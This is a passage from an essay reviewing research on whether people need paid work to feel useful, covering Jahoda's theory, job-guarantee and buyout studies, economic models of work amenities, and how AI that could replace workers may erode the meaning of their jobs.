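Marie Jahoda later developed the findings into a theory of what people get from employment. People take jobs to earn money, which she called the *manifest function* of work. Jobs also have five *latent functions*, benefits that nobody set out to provide. They divide up the day and the week (*time structure*), bring people into contact with others outside the family (*social contact*), give them a recognised place in society (*status*), keep them active (*activity*), and let them feel useful as part of a shared effort (*collective purpose*).

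Collective purpose is the closest of these to contribution. Jahoda believed that people need all five to stay mentally healthy and that almost any job supplies them. Hobbies and volunteering can supply some, but she thought they seldom fully replace a job, because people tend to become idle when nobody expects anything of them.

Paul, Scholl and colleagues (2023), in *Employment status, psychological needs, and mental health*, combined the results of earlier studies to test Jahoda's theory. Employed people reported more of all five benefits she attributed to employment than unemployed people did. Retired people lacked these benefits almost as much as the unemployed, though they were not as short of money. Homemakers did not differ clearly from people with jobs, so unpaid work at home may provide many of the same benefits.

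Each of the five benefits helped predict mental health even after the researchers controlled for the other four and for money. Together with money, they accounted for 19 per cent of the differences in mental health between people, which is a substantial share. Part of this link may exist because depression makes it harder to keep a routine or feel useful.

*Is any job better than no job?* (Beck, Warren and Lyonette, 2024) discusses criticisms of the theory at length. Some critics object that Jahoda's later work played down poverty, and others that it glorified paid work of any kind. Beck and colleagues argue that a bad job can deprive people of the same things that unemployment does. A worker on call who learns each morning whether there is a shift has little time structure, and a graduate in a job that needs no degree may not get much status from it.

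### A guaranteed job in the same town

In October 2020 the Austrian employment service began offering a job to everyone in Gramatneusiedl, the municipality that includes Marienthal, who had been out of work for at least nine months. Kasy and Lehner helped to design the trial and evaluated it in *Employing the unemployed of Marienthal* (2025). They matched 62 people in pairs by age, sex, education and similar characteristics, then chose at random which member of each pair would start four months before the other. After about eight weeks of training, participants took subsidised jobs with ordinary employers or joined a new social enterprise, where they did work such as renovating furniture, looking after public gardens and helping elderly residents. They could refuse a job without losing their benefits, but nobody who was offered one refused it.

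In February 2021, the first group had jobs and the second was still in training. On a scale from 0 to 1, the first group scored 0.68 on an index of Jahoda's five benefits and money, and the second scored 0.57. People with jobs also reported higher wellbeing. They felt more active and better recognised, but the gains in purpose and time structure were small enough to be due to chance. Symptoms of anxiety and depression hardly differed between the groups. Only about 43 people answered these questions, so the trial could easily have missed a modest effect.

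Jobs also raised average monthly income from 888 euros to 1,280, and the largest gain on Jahoda's list was relief from financial strain. So unlike the camp trial, this one can't separate the effect of the role from that of the money. It does show that the benefits can last beyond eight weeks, because participants were still doing better a year later than unemployed people in similar towns.

The second group rated their social status as highly as the first, even though they had not yet started work. Both groups rated it higher than unemployed people in the other towns did, but that comparison is rough because only about a third of the people in those towns answered the survey. Perhaps people felt better about their place in society as soon as they had a job to go to.

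A few hours of work a week may bring most of the benefit. *A shorter working week for everyone* (Kamerāde et al., 2019) used surveys that followed more than 70,000 British adults between 2009 and 2018. When people without paid work took a job of up to eight hours a week, their risk of mental health problems fell by about 30 per cent on average. Longer hours brought no clear further improvement. People may be more likely to take a job when they are already starting to feel better, which would exaggerate the effect. Still, the refugees improved with about seven and a half hours of work a week. If that is typical, Keynes's proposed fifteen-hour week would be more than enough for mental health, provided there was enough work to share out.

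### Money that leaves the job in place

Lottery winners receive money they didn't earn, and on the whole they do well. *Long-Run Effects of Lottery Wealth on Psychological Well-Being* (Lindqvist, Östling and Cesarini, 2020) surveyed Swedish players 5 to 22 years after a draw. People who had won large prizes were more satisfied with their lives than similar players who had won little or nothing, and the difference showed no sign of fading. The effects on day-to-day happiness and mental health were much smaller.

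Similarly, life satisfaction rose among the cash recipients in the refugee camp, but little else did. Money seems to improve how people judge their lives more than it improves their mood.

Lottery winners rarely stop working. In research on Swedish lotteries, Cesarini, Lindqvist and two colleagues found that winners reduced their earnings only modestly, by roughly one krona a year for every hundred they had won. Their experience is evidence against the idea that unearned money is bad for people, but we can learn little from it about the effects of having nothing to do.

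In an American experiment that began in 2020, the non-profit OpenResearch gave 1,000 people on low incomes $1,000 a month for three years and gave 2,000 others $50 a month. Those who received $1,000 worked one or two hours a week less on average than the others and used the time mainly for leisure. They reported less stress and better mental health in the first year, but these gains had faded by the second. They did not become noticeably unhappier for lack of purpose, but most of them still had jobs, and they all knew that the payments would stop.

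### Worse lives and ordinary days

Unemployed people consistently say they are less satisfied with their lives than people with jobs. Andreas Knabe and colleagues examined whether unemployed people also have worse days in *Dissatisfied with Life but Having a Good Day* (2010). They asked roughly a thousand employed and unemployed people in Germany to go through the previous day, activity by activity, and say how they had felt during each one.

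The unemployed felt sadder than workers when both were doing the same kind of thing. But workers spent much of the day at work, which they enjoyed less than most of their free time, while the unemployed could spend those hours doing something more pleasant. When Knabe and colleagues weighted each activity by how long it lasted, the two effects cancelled out, so the unemployed felt on average about as good over the whole day as people with jobs.

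The two findings are compatible because they come from different questions. Someone asked how she felt while cooking lunch thinks about lunch, but if she is asked how satisfied she is with her life, she may think about what she has achieved and what other people expect of her. An unemployed woman can therefore have a pleasant day and still believe that her life is going badly.

Which answer we should trust depends on why we think contribution is worth preserving. The evidence from ordinary days is reassuring if contribution matters only because it makes people feel better, but irrelevant if it matters because people want their lives to amount to something. The camp results are harder to dismiss on either view, since work there reduced depression and stress and also improved people's opinion of their lives.

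### Why retirement can be a relief

In *Changing Identity* (2014), Clemens Hetschko, Andreas Knabe and Ronnie Schöb studied Germans who were interviewed every year. Life satisfaction hardly changed on average when people retired from a job, but it rose substantially when unemployed people retired, although they had no more work than before.

Hetschko and colleagues attribute this to *social norms*, the shared expectations about how people ought to live. A 60-year-old who is looking for work feels that he is failing because people expect him to have a job. Once he retires, they no longer expect this, so he can spend his days the same way without feeling that he is failing.

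Evidence about Jahoda's five benefits fits this explanation. *The need for work* (Paul and Batinic, 2009), a survey of 998 Germans, found that employees had more time structure, social contact, purpose and activity than students, homemakers and retirees, but no different status. So retirees can seemingly lose most of what a job supplies and remain fairly satisfied, as long as they keep their status.

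Retirement also replaces unemployment benefit with a more secure pension and ends the need to apply for jobs and face rejection. Hetschko and colleagues' explanation is plausible, but relief from job-hunting could account for part of the improvement.

Retirement is also an unreliable model for a life without work. Most retirees have worked for decades and can think of their pension as something they earned. Many also go on contributing, like the neighbour who drives people to hospital. A 25-year-old whom nobody has ever needed would have no career to look back on, and we don't know whether being free of any expectation to work would make up for that.

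### Courtiers and committee women

Some groups of people in history never expected to work. In her Asterisk magazine essay *After Work, We’ll Have Each Other*, Clara Collier (2026) looks at several of them to see what people might do if AI took over all economically necessary labour.

The first is the French court at Versailles under Louis XIV. Some aristocrats had real duties in government or war, but the courtiers spent their days mostly on gossip and intrigue. The memoirist duc de Saint-Simon spent much of his life disputing rank, such as whether certain magistrates could keep ceremonial headgear on in front of dukes. The court had some of the best theatre in Europe, but according to Collier the courtiers went to see who else was there. The historian Antoine Lilti found that conversation in the Paris salons was also overwhelmingly gossip.

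Collier's second group, upper-class women in a Midwestern American city, is more ordinary. The sociologist Susan Ostrander described them in a 1984 book. Only one had a job, and they spent much of their time raising money for hospitals, the opera and local charities. Most enjoyed it, but about a third disliked it and did it because women of their class were supposed to. None cared much whether the work achieved anything, and one told Ostrander, "It's that illusion of being useful that's satisfying."

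Keynes thought that most of the idle rich had failed disastrously. Ostrander's women had not, but they filled their time by inventing duties, which suggests that leisure alone did not satisfy them. If they were right to doubt that their work achieved much, they contributed little. The work still gave many of them a pleasant life, which weakens the claim that people need to be useful to be happy.

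Collier concludes that people need the respect of their peers and a way to understand their place in society, rather than work or even a larger purpose. A job gives them a chance to earn that respect by what they do. She fears that without jobs, respect would depend on family and connections, and people would spend their time guarding their position and keeping outsiders away. She finds the same habits among Italian Americans in Boston's West End in the 1950s, who had jobs but didn't think much about them. Their friendships were close and warm, but they bullied boys who did too well at school.

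These cases are few, and Collier admits the comparison with the future is loose. The courtiers were born into centuries of feudal custom and lived off other people's work, and their rank was worth having because most people lacked it. Ostrander's women had husbands with jobs and lived in a country that admires hard work, which may be why they felt they had to give something back. If everyone were equally free from work, people might or might not split into small, jealous groups as the courtiers did.

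### If nobody's work is needed

Nearly everyone in the modern studies lived among people who worked, or had grown up expecting to work. Part of their unhappiness may therefore come from falling short of a standard that would disappear with the jobs. The economist Andrew Clark reported in 2003 that unemployment hurt people in Britain less when more of those around them were unemployed. The improvement at retirement suggests the same. Marienthal is a reason for caution, since almost the whole village lost its work at once and the men still became aimless. But they were also hungry, and the rest of the country still expected men to have jobs.

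The refugee camp is perhaps the closest thing we have to a society without work. The refugees in the study received rations whether they worked or not, and only 11 per cent had worked in the previous month. A man there could hardly feel he was the only one without a job, yet a few hours of work still did him good. But he had also lost his country and had almost nothing else to do. In a rich society he could travel, study or play football, so work might do him much less good.

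The job was also rare. Five people in each block took part, so a worker had something most of his neighbours wanted. We don't know whether the job would have improved his standing in the family as much if all his brothers had had it too, or if the family could already afford everything his wages could buy.

Most importantly, the workers had reason to believe that somebody wanted the information they collected. If machines did everything better, workers would know that a camera could count their neighbours more accurately. Hussam and colleagues did not test whether people would still give up 200 taka to do the job if they knew that.

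## How economists put a price on the wish to contribute

The refugees in Bangladesh who turned down 200 taka so that they could do an unpaid job put a price on that job. If economists knew the price for everyone, they could say how much money, if any, would make up for losing a role. They can't learn this from the standard textbook model, because it gives work no value beyond its pay. In that model, people get satisfaction from consuming goods and from free time. They work only to buy goods, and they stop when another hour's pay is worth less to them than another hour off. W. Stanley Jevons, one of the founders of modern economics, wrote in 1871 that "we labor to produce with the sole object of consuming".

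The worker in economics textbooks would quit her job if her pay continued without it. She would even quit for somewhat less than her pay, because she would gain free time. If real workers are like that, losing their jobs to AI would deprive them of income but not of purpose.

### A model in which people can like their work

The economists Korinek and Juelfs (2022), in *Preparing for the (Non-Existent?) Future of Work*, keep both parts of the textbook model and add a third for *work amenities*, the benefits of working other than pay, such as purpose, company or status. A person's satisfaction is then

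u(c) + v(1 − l) + x(al).

Here c is her consumption and l is the share of her available time that she works, so 1 − l is her free time. The amenity she gets from each unit of work is a, which is zero for someone who cares only about pay and negative for someone whose job is dangerous or humiliating. The functions u, v and x give her satisfaction from consumption, free time and amenities. Each function rises with its input, but each extra unit adds less than the one before.

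The price of a job in this model is its *compensating differential*, the guaranteed income that would leave a worker exactly as well off not working as working. Suppose the three functions are ln c, ln(1 − l) and ln(1 + al), which keep the arithmetic simple. A woman would earn 1 if she worked all her available time, and she has an income of 0.5 from other sources. Her job takes half her time, so she earns 0.5 and consumes 1. Her satisfaction is ln 1 + ln 0.5 + ln(1 + 0.5a). If she gave up the job for a guaranteed income of z, her satisfaction would be ln(0.5 + z), because the other two terms would be zero. She is equally well off either way when

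0.5 + z = 0.5 × (1 + 0.5a), which gives z = 0.25a.

If a is 1.5, she needs 0.375, or 75 per cent of what she earned. If a is 3, she needs 0.75, or 150 per cent, so she would be worse off without the job even if she kept her full pay.

If the satisfaction from consumption has a ceiling, someone who loves her job enough would refuse any sum to give it up. If satisfaction instead rises with the logarithm of consumption, it has no ceiling, and a large enough sum can make up for the loss of any job. Korinek and Juelfs suggest that most workers would accept less than their pay to give up their jobs. They cite a Gallup survey in which nearly 85 per cent of employees worldwide were not engaged in their work. The survey is a loose guide, since an employee can be bored by his job and still like being needed.

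### When work would end

Korinek and Juelfs then ask who should work as machines produce more. They imagine a *planner* who can distribute work and income freely and wants to maximize the sum of everyone's satisfaction. If nobody cares about amenities, the planner gives everyone the same income and assigns more work to the people who produce more. The most productive people end up worst off, with the same income as everyone else but less free time.

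A person should do at least a little work if

w·u′(c) + a·x′(0) > v′(1),

where w is what she would produce by working all her available time. The first term is the value of the extra goods she makes, the second is the value of the first bit of amenity, and v′(1) is the cost of giving up the first bit of free time. As machines make everyone richer, extra goods add less satisfaction, so u′(c) shrinks. If machines also make human labour less useful, w shrinks too. The planner therefore phases out work, beginning with people who produce little and don't enjoy their jobs. Korinek and Juelfs contrast this with welfare systems that require people with low productivity to work.

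Eventually the first term almost disappears. Only people for whom a is greater than v′(1)/x′(0) should still work, and they should work even if they produce nothing.

In the example, v′(1) and x′(0) both equal 1, so the threshold is a = 1. A woman who could earn 1 and gets no amenity from work should stop once her other income reaches 1. If a is 0.8, she should carry on until it reaches 5, and if a is 1.5, she should never stop entirely. When the wage is zero and her consumption is secure, the best share of time to work is (a − 1)/2a. If a is 0.8, this is negative, so she should not work at all. If a is 1.5, it is one-sixth, which for someone with 90 hours a week to divide between work and leisure is fifteen hours and happens to be the number Keynes proposed.

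The woman with a = 1.5 would give up her half-time job in exchange for three-quarters of its pay, yet she would also like to work a few hours a week for nothing. Both can be true because losing half her free time is much worse than losing a sixth of it. The payment someone would accept to give up a whole job can therefore understate how much they want a role. Anyone who demands more than full pay is above the threshold, as Korinek and Juelfs show, but people who would accept less may be above it too.

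A more serious weakness of the model as an account of contribution is that it holds a fixed for a worker and her job, whether or not anybody needs what she produces. That is reasonable for some amenities, since a pointless job can still get people out of bed and give them colleagues to talk to. It is less plausible for purpose, since the students in Hangzhou typed more when they believed the researchers needed the typing. If the woman's a fell from 1.5 to 0.8 when she learned that a machine could do her job, her best choice under the model would change from working to resting.

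The model also counts everything outside work as leisure, so the retired woman who drives patients to hospital and her neighbour who watches films would both have l = 0.

### When to pay people to work

If people judge correctly what work does for them and affect nobody else by working, the planner can leave the choice to them and has no reason to pay them more than the value of what they produce. Korinek and Juelfs identify two exceptions.

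A person's work can benefit others in ways that her wage does not reflect. Colleagues enjoy each other's company, for example, so someone who leaves makes the workplace a little worse for those who stay. Satisfactory jobs may also make a country more politically stable. An employer has no reason to count these benefits when deciding whether to automate a job, so it may automate too much. But work can also harm others. Commuters slow each other down, and someone who works hard to gain status lowers the status of the people she overtakes.

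The other exception arises when people misjudge what work does for them. Korinek and Juelfs imagine a man who spends his days lonely when he would be happier in a job that gave him regular hours and company. Another man may make the opposite mistake, telling himself that work is essential to his happiness when he would be happier spending more time with his family.

The model's formula for the right subsidy combines the two cases. If B is the value to others of a little more work by this person, and â is the amenity she expects from working, the subsidy for each unit of work is

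s = [B + a·x′(al) − â·x′(âl)] / u′(c).

The second and third terms together measure how much she underestimates the benefit to herself. If the total is negative, the planner should tax her work instead.

Suppose the woman with a = 1.5 believes her a is only 0.8. Suppose also that her work has no effect on others and the wage is zero. Without a subsidy she would stay at home, although she would be better off working a sixth of her time. To get her to work that much, the subsidy would need a full-time rate of 49 per cent of her consumption. Since she would work only a sixth of full time, she would receive about 8 per cent of her consumption. A rich society would have to offer more money to correct the same mistake, because the formula divides by u′(c), which falls as people get richer.

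Korinek and Juelfs doubt that governments should use this argument for long. People disagree about what work does for society, so a subsidy or a work requirement may let some impose their ideas on others. There may also be better ways to provide the same benefits. Korinek and Juelfs note that retirement tends to make people happier, and they hope that new customs could give everyone the identity and companionship that jobs now provide. They would support jobs for people who want them during the transition, but they expect people to be best off with a basic income in the long run if machines do everything more cheaply.

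This argument is more convincing for some benefits than for others. A club can provide company and routine, but it is much harder to make people feel useful without giving them something useful to do. As for misjudgement, most of the refugees who had done the job for eight weeks plainly knew that they valued it. Someone who has never had a role might not know whether she would value one, but a few weeks' trial might show her more cheaply than a permanent subsidy would.

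### Asking workers for their price

Julian Jacobs, a political economist at the University of Oxford and Google DeepMind, asked workers for something very close to their compensating differential. *What is Work For?* (Jacobs, 2026) reports his survey of 8,234 working-age adults in Britain, the United States, Denmark and India. Workers said what percentage of their salary, paid as a guaranteed income, would persuade them to leave their job. The scale went up in steps of ten percentage points to 120 per cent.

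According to *What is Work For?*, a slight majority of workers would leave their jobs if they could still have 80 per cent of their salary, and about three-quarters would leave if they could have 100 per cent. One-fifth would stay even if they could have 120 per cent. That share hardly varies with income, at 21 per cent of low earners, 18 per cent of middle earners and 22 per cent of high earners. It is 21 per cent among white-collar workers and 17 per cent among blue-collar workers, so attachment to work is not limited to people with interesting careers.

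Jacobs also sorted workers by their main reason for valuing their job. A third had *intrinsic* motives, such as a sense of purpose, learning or contributing to society. Another 26 per cent mainly valued their job for pay and benefits, 23 per cent for companionship and belonging, and 17 per cent for status. Only the intrinsic category is close to the wish to contribute, and it also includes people who simply like learning.

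These motives have surprisingly little effect on the price. The median intrinsically motivated worker wanted 80 per cent of salary, and the median worker motivated by pay wanted 70 per cent. But after Jacobs adjusted for income, occupation, country and similar differences, the average gap was only about two percentage points, or five to six when he accounted for people who refused every offer. Nearly a quarter of the intrinsic group refused every offer, compared with a fifth of all workers, which implies that roughly 18 per cent of workers outside the intrinsic group also refused. Some of them may want to contribute even though they didn't name it as their main motive. Others may not trust a guarantee, or may not be able to imagine life without a job.

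Answers below 100 per cent are particularly hard to interpret. A worker who asks for 80 per cent might enjoy the job, or might dislike it but have little use for more free time. In Korinek and Juelfs's model, only asking for more than full pay shows that a worker values the job's amenities more than the free time it takes up. By that test, the survey gives clear evidence of strong attachment for between a fifth and a quarter of workers.

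Nobody in the survey had to act on their answer, and it is easier to imagine leaving a job than to resign. People who actually receive money seem to hold on to work more than the survey would suggest. Swedish lottery winners, for example, rarely stopped working. But few prizes replace a salary for life, and the winners could keep both the money and the job, whereas Jacobs's respondents had to choose.

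Google DeepMind, which supported the survey and employs Jacobs, develops the kind of systems that might replace these workers. The finding that most people would happily leave their jobs on full pay could suit the company. Jacobs's main conclusion is less convenient for it, because he argues that a basic income may be necessary but could still fail to make up for what people lose. The funding is a reason for other researchers to repeat the survey. Replication matters more for the division of workers into four types, which Jacobs devised himself, than for the simple percentages.

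The question was also about one person leaving work while everyone else carried on. Someone who leaves alone can still find people who need help, and *What is Work For?* notes that some respondents may have planned to do meaningful unpaid work instead. When asked separately what they would do if they had a guaranteed income but could no longer do their current job, people with non-monetary motives were more likely to choose volunteering or similar activities. Those activities might be harder to find if AI took over most useful work. But the shame of not working might fade if nobody else worked either. So we can't get the cost of ending work for everyone by adding up the individual prices.

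People answer differently when asked to choose a whole society. Time (2026) reported a survey of more than 1,000 people in 60 countries, in which 52 per cent preferred a world with guaranteed jobs and 39 per cent one with guaranteed incomes. Distrust may be part of the reason. Gina Neff, a Cambridge researcher who was not involved in the survey, told the magazine that people are more confident of getting ahead through work than of receiving a good and stable income from an AI economy.

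In the Collective Intelligence Project's *Built on Shared Knowledge*, many people who preferred a society with guaranteed jobs cited identity, purpose and social connection. Some feared that a society without jobs would have more crime and drug use. That worry is about other people's behaviour, so it need not affect how much money someone would want in return for leaving his own job. In Korinek and Juelfs's terms, people with this worry believe that work has large benefits for others. They might therefore accept money to leave their own jobs and still vote for a job guarantee, without contradicting themselves.

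### Half the hours, or a lottery prize

A similar study shows how much the details of an offer matter. *On Paying Workers to Stop Working* (Pelc 2025), published in *Perspectives on Politics*, reports three surveys of more than 7,500 Americans in total. Krzysztof Pelc was interested in schemes like the Dutch government's offer to pay dairy farmers to stop farming, which had led to nationwide protests.

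In the first survey, people with jobs rated how willing they would be to stop working for a monthly cheque equal to their full salary. When Pelc did not say who would pay, 69 per cent leaned towards accepting and a quarter towards refusing. That is close to Jacobs's result at full pay. But average willingness was 7.07 out of 10 if the cheque came from the former employer and 6.39 if it came from the government, whereas in the textbook model of work the source of the money would make no difference.

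In the second survey, some respondents could keep their full salary and health insurance if they stopped working, while others could keep both if they halved their hours. Average willingness was 6.86 for stopping and 8.17 for halving. If people wanted only money and free time, they should have been more willing to stop than to halve their hours.

The woman with a = 1.5 in the earlier example would make the same choice. If her income were the same whatever she did, her first choice would be to halve her hours, her second to stop altogether, and her last to keep her full hours. The survey therefore supports the idea that people who would accept a buyout may still want some work. The sample is a weakness, though, because only 36 per cent of respondents worked full time, and those without a job, such as students or pensioners, had to imagine one as well as the offer.

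The third survey compared a government scheme with a lottery prize. Both would pay the person's current income for life, adjusted for inflation. The scheme required people to stop working, but lottery winners could choose whether to continue. Pelc found that average willingness to stop working was 6.58 out of 10 for the lottery and 6.34 for the scheme.

People were slightly more willing to stop working after a lottery win than under the government scheme. This is unexpected, because a lottery winner could keep her wages as well as the prize, while the scheme required people to give up their wages to get the money. They seem to have disliked taking money from the government enough to outweigh the extra income. Republicans were warier than others of the government scheme but no less willing to stop working after a lottery win. Protestants were more reluctant to stop in both cases, and being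 Protestant predicted staying in work after a lottery win better than anything else Pelc measured. Here too, only 54 per cent of the sample had a job to give up.

These results suggest that people can refuse a buyout for several reasons. They may want to keep working, dislike government programmes, or have grown up believing that idleness is wrong. Economists include only the first in what they call a work amenity, although the last can feel like one.

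People whose jobs were more exposed to automation or to moving abroad were more willing to accept a buyout and identified less with their work. Pelc can't tell whether the threat made them care less or whether the threatened jobs were less rewarding to begin with. If the threat was the cause, the price people put on their jobs may fall as machines improve. A government that waited could then buy people out for less, but they might be asking for less because they had already lost some of what made the job worth keeping.

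### Whether human work would still be needed

A price measures how much workers want to keep working, not whether anyone would need their work. *We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) examines an economy with *artificial general intelligence*, which Restrepo defines as the ability to do all economically valuable work with computers, given enough computing power. He assumes that computing power keeps growing without limit. Restrepo, an economist at Yale, has been on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council since May 2025.

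Restrepo distinguishes two kinds of work. The economy can't keep expanding unless there is more *bottleneck work* or the value of that work rises without limit. Likely examples are producing energy, delivering goods and doing science. *Supplementary work* is valuable, but the economy can expand indefinitely while the amount of it stays the same. He suggests arts and crafts, hospitality, design and perhaps academic economics as examples.

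He shows that machines will eventually do all types of bottleneck work, though people may do some of it alongside them. Imagine that computers did everything except deliver goods, and that delivery was a bottleneck. As computing power grew, factories could make more and more, but the number of human drivers would stay the same. Delivery would become valuable enough to justify spending computing power on it. The same argument applies to any other bottleneck left entirely to people. People may keep some supplementary work, because computing power is more valuable elsewhere.

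Human work still has value in this economy because a person who does a job that a computer could do frees computing power for other uses. Her wage equals the value of the computing power she frees. Supplementary workers earn less than the value of the computing power needed to replace them, since otherwise automating their jobs would be profitable.

Restrepo even finds that total wages would be at least as high as before. If they were lower, a group of workers could do better by producing things on their own without AI. This argument assumes that people and computing power are the only scarce resources. If workers also needed land and energy, they might have to compete with machines for them. Korinek and Juelfs take more seriously the possibility that wages would fall below the cost of keeping a person alive.

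Even with good wages, workers would matter less and less to the economy. Suppose output today is the square root of the product of computing power and labour. If half the workers stopped working, output would fall by 29 per cent, however many computers there were. In Restrepo's future economy, the contributions of people and computers are added instead. If people provide the equivalent of 100 units of computing power and computers provide 10,000, losing half the workers would reduce output by about half of one per cent. Wages would be about 1 per cent of output, a share that approaches zero as computing power grows.

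At the top of the range Restrepo uses, a human brain performs about 10¹⁸ calculations a second, or roughly 10²⁸ for everyone alive. He cites an estimate that computers might eventually perform 10⁵⁴ a second.

Restrepo concludes that work has given people the sense that others would miss them, but that it would no longer do so in the world he describes. If half of us stopped working today, he writes, the economy would collapse, but in that world "we would not be missed".

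That is true of the economy as a whole, but few people today could damage an economy by staying at home. When the volunteer driver catches flu, national output hardly changes, but her passengers still need a lift. Restrepo's result also leaves room for contributions as small as hers. If no computing power is available to replace a theatre company, closing it would deprive the audience of something they value, even though the economy would keep growing. But the actors might know that a machine could have played their parts, and that they kept their jobs only because the computing power was being used for nuclear fusion.

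## How a machine that could do the job changes the job

An actor who learns that a machine could have played her part still has the same lines, audience and pay. In *Replaceable but Employed*, University of Toronto economist Gans (2026) argues that her job has become worse anyway, and that this may make her more likely to be replaced. The paper examines the period between a machine becoming able to do a job and an employer installing it, which may never happen.

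### What the worker loses

Gans assumes that workers can care about two things besides pay. The first is useful output, as when a nurse is glad that her patient recovers. The second is attributable contribution, the part of that good she believes would not exist without her performance. A capable machine does not change the first, since the patient recovers just as well, but it reduces the second, because the nurse now thinks the patient would have recovered without her.

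How much it shrinks depends on what she thinks would have happened if she hadn't done the work. Gans calls this the *perceived fallback*, according to SmarterArticles' *AI Takes the Meaning First* (2026), a blog post about the July version of the paper, which he has since revised. Before the machine, the fallback might be a less skilled colleague, a clumsier method or nobody at all. Afterwards, it is what she thinks the machine would have done.

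Her loss depends on whether she believes a machine could do her job. If a laboratory has such a machine, she loses nothing until she hears about it, but a convincing video of one that doesn't work yet could harm her straight away. Gans uses the word *salience* for how much workers think about the machine's ability, which is separate from how good the machine is.

### The sums

Suppose a worker's next-best option is worth 20 to her, and her sense of making a difference is worth 3. An employer can hire her for 17, because 17 in pay plus 3 in meaning matches her next-best option. (She may also value useful output, but that doesn't change, so we can leave it out.) Her work is worth 30 to the employer, who keeps 13. A machine that does equally good work costs 18, so the employer doesn't buy it, because that would leave only 12.

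The 3 comes from comparing her work, which is worth 30, with the fallback. Suppose the work would be worth 24 without her, and she values the difference of 6 at half its size. Once she knows about a machine whose work is also worth 30, the difference falls to zero, and so does the 3. She now needs a wage of 20, which would leave the employer 10. The machine leaves 12, so the employer buys it, even though the work is still worth 30 and the machine is no cheaper than before. SmarterArticles likens this to what the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo call *so-so automation*, in which machines replace people without producing much more than the people did.

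A machine can do harm even if it is worse than the worker and never used. If the machine's work is worth 28, the worker still makes a difference of 2, which she values at 1, and her wage rises to 19. This leaves the employer with 11, down from 13 before anyone knew about the machine. The employer still keeps her on, because the machine would leave only 10.

These figures assume that the worker can insist on full compensation. Many people can't, because they would lose a pension by leaving or have skills that only one firm needs. If such a worker stays on for 17.5, she is 2.5 worse off than before, and the employer now keeps 12.5 and has no reason to buy the machine. In this example, a worker keeps her job if she accepts the loss and is replaced if she can demand full compensation, though in that case she has an equally good alternative. Higher pay changes who bears the loss, but it doesn't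 restore the work's meaning.

A job that people used to find meaningful can even become a better target for automation than one they never cared about. Suppose a worker who found her job meaningful produces work worth 30, and a machine's work would be worth 32. She now feels she is making things worse by 2 and needs to be paid 21 to accept the job, which leaves the employer 9. A colleague who does the same work purely for the money still costs 20, which leaves 10. If the machine costs 22.5, it leaves 9.5, so the employer will use it to replace the first worker but not the second.

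### Why a developer can profit from the loss

An employer that had built the original machine for its own use would have good reason to keep it secret, because its profit would fall from 13 to 12 once its workers knew, even if it then installed the machine.

Suppose instead that an outside developer can supply the machine for 18. As long as the worker is content with 17, no employer will pay more than that for the machine, so the developer can't sell it. But if the developer first shows the public what the machine can do, the worker will need 20, and the employer will pay up to 20 for the machine. At a fee of 19.5, the developer makes 1.5, while the employer keeps 10.5 instead of 13. The developer gains 1.5 and the employer loses 2.5, so everyone taken together is worse off by 1.

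Gans calls this a *meaning externality* because the developer destroys something other people valued and doesn't compensate them. Workers bear the loss unless wages rise enough to make up for it, in which case their employers do. An employer that builds its own machine considers the loss only to the extent that it has to raise wages, so it could also impose a loss on workers who have nowhere else to go. A public demonstration affects everyone in the occupation, including people whose employers will never buy the machine.

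This is why Gans distinguishes technical quality from publicity. If a developer improves its machine so that the work is worth 31 instead of 30, the improvement creates 1 of extra value. A more spectacular demonstration creates no extra value, but it can still raise the fee by making human work more expensive. According to SmarterArticles, this gives developers a reason to spend more on publicity, including impressive benchmark results, than buyers' need for information would justify.

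All of this is theory, and the size of the effect depends on how much of people's reward comes from feeling needed. The Lego experiment suggests that this share can be large, but in Jacobs's survey the workers who cared most about purpose asked for only slightly more money to leave than others did. If feeling needed is worth 0.3 to a typical worker rather than 3, a developer would rarely make a sale by destroying that feeling.

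### Is it only a flattering belief?

SmarterArticles reports that Gans accepts that his calculation counts it as a benefit when a worker believes that much depends on her, even if the truth would dispel that belief. Showing her that a machine can do the job equally well might still seem to do her a favour, since she would lose only a flattering and mistaken belief.

The objection is stronger against some workers than others. Before anyone invented the machine, the worker in the example was right, because without her the work would have been worth 24. The invention made her belief false, but she had not been fooling herself, any more than a ferryman has when a new bridge makes him unnecessary. If the machine had existed for years without her knowledge, she was mistaken and the objection has more force. It also applies to people who overrated themselves from the start, as the makers of the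 badly folded origami seem to have done. Most employers could already have found another person to do the job, and some workers must have avoided thinking about that.

A truthful demonstration of a machine can also leave people with a false belief. If a worker's job is worth 30 and a machine that could do it would cost 40, no employer would use the machine if she stayed at home, so as much depends on her as before. If she feels unnecessary after seeing it perform, she has confused what the machine can do with what would happen without her. The actors in Restrepo's future economy might make the same mistake.

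Hiding what machines can do would be hard to justify. A 20-year-old choosing a trade needs to know, and so does a patient choosing between a surgeon and a robot. The objection is therefore a good reason not to suppress demonstrations, but they may still leave some people worse off. Philosophers also disagree about whether being replaceable should make a contribution matter less.

### Robots in European industry

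To test Gans's model properly, researchers would have to tell some workers about a capable machine, keep everything else about their jobs the same and see what wage they asked for. The closest large study, *Robots, meaning, and self-determination* (Nikolova, Cnossen and Nikolaev, 2024), examines industrial robots that employers had already installed. It combined surveys of workers in 20 European countries in 2010, 2015 and 2021 with the number of robots per 10,000 workers in 14 industries, using a statistical method intended to separate the effect of the robots from other changes in the same industries.

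Doubling the number of robots reduced the meaning that people found in their work by 0.9 per cent and their autonomy by 1 per cent. The number of robots per worker rose by an average of 389 per cent between 2005 and 2020, which implies a loss of meaning of about 3.5 per cent. If the food and drink industry adopted as many robots as the car industry, the estimated loss would be 6.8 per cent.

So people can keep their jobs and find them less meaningful, as Gans expects, though the reason may be different. Robots can set the pace of work, reduce the variety of tasks and leave workers with fewer colleagues to talk to. Any of these changes could make work less meaningful, even to someone who never wondered whether a machine could replace her. Nikolova and colleagues found that the loss of meaning was much the same whatever people's tasks and skills. If feeling replaceable were the main cause,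 we would expect the greatest loss among people with routine tasks, which are what robots do best.

Autonomy followed a different pattern. People with repetitive tasks lost more of it, and people who worked with computers lost none, perhaps because they were in charge of a machine themselves.

Other studies disagree about whether fear of replacement makes workers less satisfied with their jobs. Schwabe and Castellacci found in 2020 that workers in Norway were more afraid of being replaced when robots arrived in their area, and that this fear made them less satisfied. About 40 per cent of the workers in their sample thought smart machines might take over their tasks. Gorny and Woodard, using American and European data, also found that people in jobs that were easier to automate were less satisfied, but they attributed this to the jobs already being monotonous and not very meaningful, rather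 than to fear of machines.

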